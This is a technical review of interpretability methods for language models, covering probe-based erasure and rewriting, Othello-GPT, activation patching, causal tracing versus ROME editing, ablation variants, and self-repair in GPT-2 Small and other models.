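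Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that earlier critics studied only linear erasure, and that they tested whether a model could be fine-tuned to use a property after its removal when they should have tested whether the model already uses it. The objection about fine-tuning doesn't fit Kumar and colleagues' main experiments, which kept the classifier frozen during erasure. The objection about linear erasure is fair, and it led Canby and colleagues to compare erasure with rewriting.

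### Rewriting a property

Rewriting changes a property to its opposite value. In *MidSteer* (2026), erasing a concept makes its covariance with the activations zero, while switching it to its opposite reverses the sign of that covariance. In the two-dimensional example, erasure moves the activation for "The keys near the cabinets" onto the probe's boundary, where w·h = 0. Rewriting moves it to the other side, for example to w·h = −2.2.

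Rewriting information leads to a more specific prediction about behaviour than erasing it. If a model loses the information about whether a subject is singular or plural, it should guess between "is" and "are", but many other kinds of damage could also make it guess. If "plural" is changed to "singular", the model should consistently choose "is". Rewriting also corresponds to an ordinary change in the input, such as replacing "keys" with "key". Erasing has no such equivalent, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural in the way an erased activation is meant to be.

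Canby and colleagues judge an intervention by two measures. *Completeness* is how fully it changes the targeted property, and *selectivity* is how little it changes others. They calculate both with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention. Let δ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions, i.e. half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Then:

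- For rewriting, completeness is 1 − δ(P, P\*), where P is the validation probe's prediction after the intervention and P\* gives the new value a probability of 1.
- For erasure, completeness is 1 − [k/(k − 1)] δ(P, U), where U gives each of the k possible values the same probability.
- Selectivity is 1 − δ(P′, P″)/m, where P′ and P″ are the predictions for another property before and after the intervention, and m is the largest shift possible.
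- Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S).

For example, suppose a researcher rewrites a singular subject as plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probability that the last noun is plural moves from 0.8 to 0.5, then δ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, so selectivity is 0.625. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is 0.74. Using the harmonic mean prevents an intervention that does nothing from scoring well just because it is perfectly selective.

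Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target was the subject's number, and the property to preserve was the number of the distractor. Two methods, INLP and RLACE, erase. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes activations to the other side of each probe's boundary. The remaining three (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) adjust the activation, within a set limit, until a non-linear probe predicts the opposite value. At the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

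| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear rewriting | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear rewriting | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear rewriting | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear rewriting | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Erasure was the least reliable at nearly every layer. The switch may occur because BERT encodes number non-linearly in its earlier layers and more linearly near the output. Rewriting also changed behaviour more than erasure did. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this to nearly zero in most settings.

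These results don't resolve the objection about collateral damage, because the erasure methods were the most selective. Rewriting was more reliable only because it was more complete, and the completeness scores may understate how much erasure removed. About 70% of the subjects in the data were singular. If a validation probe received an activation without any information about number and predicted that base rate, the formula would give the erasure a completeness of only 0.60. The validation probes were also never trained on erased activations. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it a likely reason for the low scores. They attribute the scores more to the idea of an activation without a number than to any particular method. They did not test LEACE.

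### Judging an intervention with another probe

This approach is partly circular, because researchers use interventions out of concern that a probe may read something the model doesn't use, then check the intervention with another probe. If both probes read the same unused direction, an intervention can have perfect completeness without affecting the information the model relies on. Training the validation probe on separate data, in which the two nouns' numbers vary independently, makes the probe less likely to confuse one noun's number with the other's, but doesn't show that it reads number the way the model does.

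The model's behaviour is a more independent check, but it is also what the experiment is meant to explain. Canby and colleagues take the larger behavioural effects of reliable methods as support for their measure. As they recognise, this makes sense only if BERT uses the subject's number to choose verbs. Selectivity is also limited to the properties that researchers thought to measure, in this case just one.

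Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same measures to the last layer of two other models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. On the Wikipedia sentences, AlterRep's reliability in Llama was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for FGSM and 0.47 for PGD. In Pythia it was 0.49, and both other methods scored 0.61. AlterRep's advantage at the last layer therefore depends on the model. The paper compared only methods that rewrite, so its results don't show whether rewriting is also more reliable than erasure in larger models.

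The paper's own method, HDMI, intervenes without a probe by moving the activation in the direction that most increases the logit of "are" relative to "is". It was the most reliable method on these sentences in both models (0.87 and 0.89). But because HDMI directly optimizes for the verb, a change of verb is not evidence that the model uses the subject's number.

### The Othello board

In one well-studied case, researchers could judge an intervention by behaviour alone. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. The model received only lists of moves such as "C5, D6", not board positions, and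 learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer. A non-linear probe was wrong on 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% when the probe was trained on a network with random weights. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square as holding a different disc. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because those layers also used unedited activations and partly restored the original disc.

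They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the *edited* board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for such boards from its training games, so this is good evidence that the later layers work out legal moves from the encoded board.

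The test also avoids judging one probe by another, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal when one disc changes. The predictions would contain errors if the edit failed to change that disc or disturbed others that matter for the next move, so the test checks both completeness and selectivity.

The linear probes turned out to have failed because of the choice of labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes that predicted black or white. Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for colour has to combine ownership with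 whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

The new labels also allowed a simpler intervention. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" direction removed a disc with 0.02. The model's attention heads also provided evidence for this encoding. Some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. When either player has played on a square, the first layer's heads write a vector that points almost opposite to the "empty" direction (average cosine −0.86).

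However, the model doesn't seem to rely on the full board alone. In the second half of a game, the correct moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. When they edited 1,000 late positions, the model made only 0.11 errors on average, which suggests it still uses the board alongside any shortcuts.

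## What does swapping activations between two runs show?

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other, so each inserted vector is one that the network has computed on real text. Erasing or rewriting a property requires the researcher to design a new activation, which may change the wrong thing or be unlike any activation that a real sentence produces.

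### One swap, step by step

Suppose we want to know where a model carries the number of the subject in "The keys near the cabinet". Patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a *base* input, "The key near the cabinet", and record the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
2. Run it on a *source* input, "The keys near the cabinet", record the same logit difference and save the activations.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the source. The later layers then continue as usual.

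In this invented example, the logit difference is −2.0 in the base run and 3.0 in the source run. If copying the activation at "cabinet" halfway up the network moves it to 1.0, then the normalised effect is

(patched − base) / (source − base) = (1.0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.6

An effect of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model favours "are" as strongly as if it had received the source. Researchers usually repeat the swap at many layers and positions. The results here might be:

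| What we copy from the source (invented numbers) | Patched logit difference | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| The noun "keys", before the first layer | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| The noun "keys", halfway up | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| "cabinet", halfway up | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Every position, halfway up | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| The noun "keys", after the last layer | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| "cabinet", after the last layer | 3.0 | 1.0 |

We would learn about the model only from the second and third rows, because the results in the others follow from its architecture. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the noun. After the last layer, the network computes the next word from the final position alone. If we replace every position in a layer, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that such a swap always has the same effect as changing the input, but a swap at one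 position may not. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B two versions of a film review that differed in an adjective and a verb. Swapping the activations at either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer.

The swap at "cabinet" would show that some consequence of changing "key" to "keys" has reached that position by the middle of the network, and that the later layers respond to it. This is better evidence of use than pushing activations along a direction, because the model computed the inserted vector from a real sentence. But it doesn't show which property matters, because the vector carries everything that differs between the two runs at that point.

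Researchers can narrow down what a swap reveals by choosing the pair of inputs carefully. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Swapping activations with "The Louvre is in" reveals components that deal with the landmark, while swapping with an Italian translation reveals those that deal with the language. Neither swap will reveal a component that handles something both inputs share, such as the fact that the answer is a place.

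### Restoring an answer or breaking it

Researchers often call the input that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the altered input "corrupted". Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were *necessary* to maintain it. Sufficiency here is weaker than in Schiffman's definition, which requires discarding everything outside the chosen subspace, because the corrupted run still supplies everything the two inputs have in common.

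Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring clean activations in a corrupted run can give different results from corrupting activations in a clean run. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only if two earlier components, A and B, both carry clean information. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one makes the answer wrong. If A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one recovers the right answer, and corrupting only one does nothing. Backup heads can produce this second pattern in real networks.

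The output can stay unchanged even when the model didn't encode the relevant information elsewhere, as in the case where C needs both A and B. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents patching to non-experts, is therefore wrong that an unchanged output means the information was encoded elsewhere.

A successful restoration late in the network doesn't show that the important computation happened there. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize" even if the head's output is still corrupted, because the neuron's value already reflects the head's work in the clean run.

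### The indirect object circuit

In the best-known use of patching, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

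Ordinary patching lets a change spread to every later component. Wang and colleagues developed *path patching*, which passes the change from one head to chosen recipients without letting it travel through other heads. They worked backwards from the output and identified 26 heads that together do most of the task. The main steps are:

- At the second "John", two *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and write its position. Two *induction heads* supply the same information by another route, which starts with heads that copy "John" to the token after it.
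- At the last token, four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up this position signal. Their output reduces the attention that the next heads pay to "John".
- Three *name mover heads* therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The S-inhibition heads also pass on which name is repeated, but the position signal matters more. Wang and colleagues separated the two by choosing different sources. The sentences below show how this can work for a base sentence whose answer is "Mary", the first name:

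| Source sentence | Its answer | What differs from the base |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went…, Mary gave… | John, the second name | The answer and its position |
| When John and Mary went…, Mary gave… | John, the first name | The answer only |
| When John and Mary went…, John gave… | Mary, the second name | The position only |

In the last row, both sentences call for "Mary", but if a head passes on only the position of the repeated name, copying its output should push the model towards "John". Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads using sentences with an altered position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads, but by less than 8% as much when they instead used sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions. These results are evidence about what information the heads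 carry as well as where it travels.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 Small avoids predicting whichever name is repeated, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised how often the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" left the rate at 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

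When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the remaining heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. But the circuit failed a stricter test, which compares the effect of removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. The effects should be about the same if the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. A search found sets of heads for which the results differed by up to 3.09 logits, so the circuit leaves out components that can also do the task.

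### Causal tracing and the choice of corruption

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". Their method, *causal tracing*, uses the same sentence in both runs but corrupts one by adding random (Gaussian) noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". It then restores one clean activation at a time in the corrupted run.

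Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts while the network processes the subject's last token.

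Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much such conclusions depend on the method. They replaced the noise with a matched prompt, such as "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower". The peak effect of the middle MLPs was two to five times higher with noise than with matched prompts, where it hardly stood out.

One likely reason is that noise disrupts the network's mechanisms as well as removing information. In ordinary indirect object sentences, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers swapped one name for another, the heads attended to the new answer in the same way. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the values that feed the S-inhibition heads' output then recovered only about half of the logit difference,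 compared with all of it after a name swap. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss every result obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, matched prompts gave the sharper peak.

The result also depends on which words the researcher changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

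The results also depended on the measure. With matched prompts, the MLPs' effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times their effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The same increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss heads that *lower* the score of the right answer, because they have little left to reduce if the corruption has already brought the probability close to zero.

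Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend logit differences and matched prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a weakness of logit differences. The model usually favours the wrong answer in the corrupted run, so a patch that only damages the model can bring the two logits closer and look like a partial restoration. Checking each logit separately can expose this.

Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs in several adjacent layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this produced peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as restoring the same layers separately and adding up the effects. Such a peak measures the layers' combined effect, and the layer at its centre may have only a small effect alone.

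Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise had become less popular, but researchers who edit facts in models still use it. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) used noise to trace facts in four newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all four, the effect peaked in the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. This supports the broad region Meng and colleagues identified, but it doesn't resolve the concern about noise.

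### Do effects measured one at a time add up?

A circuit diagram combines effects that researchers usually measured separately. If patching a name mover raises the logit difference by 0.5, would it still do so after a change to an S-inhibition head? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one head at a time generally can't answer this question. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head outputs u and the name mover outputs v, with 0 standing for each head's original output. The change in the name mover's effect is

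T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

If the two effects add up, T is zero. Patching only the S-inhibition head doesn't normally give Y(u, 0), because the name mover recomputes its output in response, so the researcher has to set both outputs at once.

Kadu and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small and found that T was typically 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, though the largest value in a typical run was 17.4%. In a second experiment, T also stayed below their preset limits for all eight sentence templates. So the separate measurements carry over well for these heads. But the experiment fixed the name mover's output, so it did not test how the S-inhibition heads redirect its attention, which is their main role in the circuit.

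### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by changing the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, slightly changes one MLP so that it associates a given subject with something new, such as "The Space Needle" with "Paris". The edits worked well, and they took this as support for their conclusion about where the model stores facts.

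In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts which layer is best to edit for each fact. They used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, tracing identified a layer outside the usual editing range of 4 to 9, but editing with ROME still worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. A score of 100% means the new answer's probability rose as far as it could. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8%.

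ROME succeeded almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to explain, but that can't be the only reason for the mismatch. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Its contribution was clearest when the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise added to the subject, a task that closely resembles tracing.

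These results refute the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is the layer where tracing finds it. They also give reason to doubt that a successful edit shows where the model stores a fact. As Hase and colleagues emphasise, they don't refute the tracing results. Tracing measures which activations carry information about the answer during a run, while editing depends on which weights can be changed to produce a different answer. A change in one layer may override what several others contribute. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) suggests that an edit can also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

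In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with edits to activations. Probes had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the most informative about whether an answer was true. Adding a simple vector to the outputs of these heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative than doing the same to 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which seemed to confirm that the probes had found the right heads. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads often did just as well. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads, each edited alone, could produce about the same improvement as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads.

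Tracing can also identify different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing identified layers 12, 16 and 20 for three phrasings of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and Paris. Researchers still use tracing to decide which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also compared edits to eight bands of layers. Park and Jo found that the best layers to edit overlapped with those that tracing identified but did not fully match them, so they chose layers by testing the edits directly.

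## Why can a component that matters look unimportant when it is removed?

In GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, three name mover heads copy the right name, such as "Mary", to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three, an intervention called ablation, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. Ablation usually overwrites everything a component contributes, whereas erasure tries to remove one property from an activation. If performance drops after ablation, the model probably needed the component, but a component can matter even if performance holds up, as with the name mover heads.

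### Four kinds of ablation

An ablation needs a value to put in the component's place. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 after plural subjects and 4 after singular ones, and the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 2 × (value − 5). The difference is then +2 after plural subjects and −2 after singular ones. With equal numbers of both, the four common methods give these results:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question | New logit difference |
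|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? | −10 for every phrase |
| Mean | The average over a set of inputs (5) | What happens if the component gives the same typical output for every input? | 0 for every phrase |
| Resample | The value from another input, chosen at random (6 or 4) | What happens if the component carries information about a different input? | +2 or −2 at random |
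| Optimal | The constant that keeps predictions closest to the original ones (5) | How well could the model do without this component's information about the input? | 0 for every phrase |

All four reduce the average margin in favour of the right verb from 2 to 0, but they affect individual phrases very differently. Zero ablation makes the model favour "is" far more strongly than any real phrase does, because 0 is well outside the neuron's normal range. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

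Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the inputs being averaged. Every sentence in the indirect object task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would keep the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can reduce a model's performance. The replacement can delete information about the input, or it can "spoof" later layers by inserting information that is wrong or inconsistent with the rest of the network. They propose optimal ablation to minimize spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, the effect of optimal ablation was 33.0% of that of mean ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 11.1% of that of zero ablation.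 All four methods remove all the information about the input that the component's output carries, so Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing.

Spoofing makes components look more important than they are. Redundancy has the opposite effect, and a better replacement value can't correct for it.

### When either of two components is enough

Suppose two heads, A and B, each carry the subject's number to a later neuron. The logit difference is 3.0 in a clean run, where the subject is plural, and −2.0 in a corrupted run, where it is singular. The neuron could act as an OR gate, where either head is enough to produce "are", or as an AND gate, which needs both. The heads' effects could also add up.

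| Intervention (invented numbers) | OR gate | AND gate | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A or B from the clean run | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Remove both from the clean run | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Restore A or B in the corrupted run | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Restore both in the corrupted run | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the earlier example from Heimersheim and Nanda, removing one head at a time misses the OR gate, and restoring one at a time misses the AND gate. Researchers often don't know in advance which gate is present.

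Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used both removal and restoration to test connections between components in GPT-2 Small. They classified a connection as part of an AND gate if only removal found it, as part of an OR gate if only restoration found it, and as additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, whereas for additive connections it did much more. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect. The OR gates almost always combined attention heads that do the same job, as one would expect if the heads back each other up.

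Redundancy also makes automated searches for circuits unreliable. If a search removes A first and nothing changes, it discards A. B then becomes essential, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with B, it would have discarded B and kept A. Chen and colleagues found that circuits varied less between runs when the search used both removal and restoration.

### Evidence for self-repair

In the OR gate, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. But in real networks, later components often change their output after an ablation in ways that offset the damage, which researchers call self-repair.

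After Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, they looked for heads that had begun to affect the output directly, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

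Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, which could train it to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind that was trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured each later layer's *direct effect*, which is how much that layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer.

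*The Hydra Effect* found two responses to ablating an attention layer. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more, which the paper calls the Hydra effect, and late MLPs reduced the top answer's logit less than before. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance, and nearly all of the response came from MLPs.

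Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with single heads on ordinary text. They ablated each head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 to the logit but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured this in Pythia-1B over a million tokens.

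Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms behind self-repair.

One is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new value, S′, amplifies everything that remains:

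change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, if the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation alone therefore offsets more than half of the 0.51 drop. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that it offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

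The other mechanism is *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. If we remove the head, the neuron also stops subtracting 0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible varied by prompt, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair as a whole probably has no single explanation.

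The indirect object circuit contains attention heads that work in a similar way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied two heads that lower the logit of a name that earlier heads are already promoting. When the name movers are removed, these heads suppress the name less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead attend more to the name once the name movers stop copying it.

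### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these later components already respond to the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation reveals this response rather than switching it on. Similarly, removing a weight from one side of a balance makes the counterweight's effect visible without changing the counterweight.

A single ablation can't separate these explanations because it shows the response at only one point. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They paired prompts with opposite answers and set a component's activation to

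v = m + λ(a − a′)/2

where a is its value on the current prompt, a′ is its value on the paired prompt and m is halfway between them. The *dose* λ is +1 in the clean model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the component has the opposite prompt's value. In the example with a neuron at 6 for plural subjects and 4 for singular ones, setting it to 5 is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero is a dose of −5 for a plural subject and +5 for a singular one.

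They applied this to Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the total effect on the answer. They set the core to a dose and measured how much each later direction contributed to the right answer. To do this, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the paired prompt, where the core had the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. They propose that

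contribution = own + gain × λ

The "own" term is what the direction contributes at the midpoint (λ = 0), where the core no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones. A direction is a *relay* if its gain is positive, meaning it passes on the core's signal, and a *counterweight* if its gain is negative, meaning it opposes that signal. For one neuron in Gemma, own was −0.33 on true statements and the gain was −0.73. The formula gives contributions of −1.06 at λ = +1, −0.33 at 0 and +0.40 at −1, so the neuron works against the right answer in the clean model but supports it when the core signals the wrong one. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead show a flat response up to some threshold and then a rise.

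Ahmad and colleagues used the models' weights to select directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The core could influence 81 of these directions. Of those, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

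This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear. The new doses lie between those used for fitting, so any smooth curve would fit them fairly well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about one-sixth of the line's χ² error, though the curvature barely changed the estimated gains. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off and the line no longer fitted.

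They also tested the account on GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed the line, all with negative gains: five backups, the remaining name mover and a copy-suppression head, whose gain of −0.89 was seven times the next largest. Two other backups showed no measurable response. The tenth head's response was curved, but became nearly straight when they also controlled the copy-suppression head. The results depend somewhat on the clean run. Without it, two of the later heads failed the test, and one head that the intervention could not affect passed.

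A head with a negative gain can still support the right answer overall. Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group directly supported the right name even before the ablation. A head whose own contribution is 0.8 and whose gain is −0.1 would contribute 0.7 in the clean model and 0.9 after a full reversal. It would count as a counterweight, but also as a backup in the ordinary sense, because it contributes more when the name movers fail. For such heads, the dose account explains the backup behaviour differently but doesn't show that the behaviour is an illusion.

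The account also doesn't rule out other mechanisms. Changing the dose varies only what differs between the two prompts, whereas zero ablation also removes what they share. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses Ahmad and colleagues checked, but reversing a signal may not shrink the residual stream as removing a head does. They acknowledge that some components could switch on only after an ablation. Their main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and the high proportion of counterweights may reflect how they selected the directions.

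The dose account may explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but can be far from it for individual prompts. The dose fell outside −1 to +1 in 40% of prompt pairs for one name mover and 8% for the other. Resampling from prompts for the same task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the sampled prompt's answer. Two studies that ablate the same head can therefore apply quite different interventions.

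### What a null result supports

If ablating a component changes nothing, the rest of the network can produce the same output without the information that the ablation removed. This conclusion holds only for the inputs and replacement values that the experimenter tested. An unchanged average is even weaker evidence, because improvements on some inputs can cancel out damage on others.

When removing a component doesn't change the output, we still don't know whether the component contributed to the output in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "are". A later neuron might subtract whatever the head adds, so the head makes no net contribution and the total is 0 with or without it. Alternatively, the neuron might do nothing while the head is working and add 3 when it is missing, so the total is always 3 and comes from the head in the intact model. Removing both the head and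 the neuron distinguishes the two cases, because the total stays at 0 in the first and falls from 3 to 0 in the second.

It is hard to know which components to remove together. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues prove that researchers can't always distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant component by measuring individual components in the intact model. Their method removes a set of components that the researcher already suspects, such as the name movers, and ranks every other head by how much its own ablation effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%.

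They also removed the name movers while holding the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, so those heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. This is direct evidence that the selected heads were compensating for the loss. The ranking was less informative elsewhere, with an average correlation with measured repair of only 0.12 across twelve tests on four kinds of head. Failing to find backups this way therefore doesn't show that there are none.

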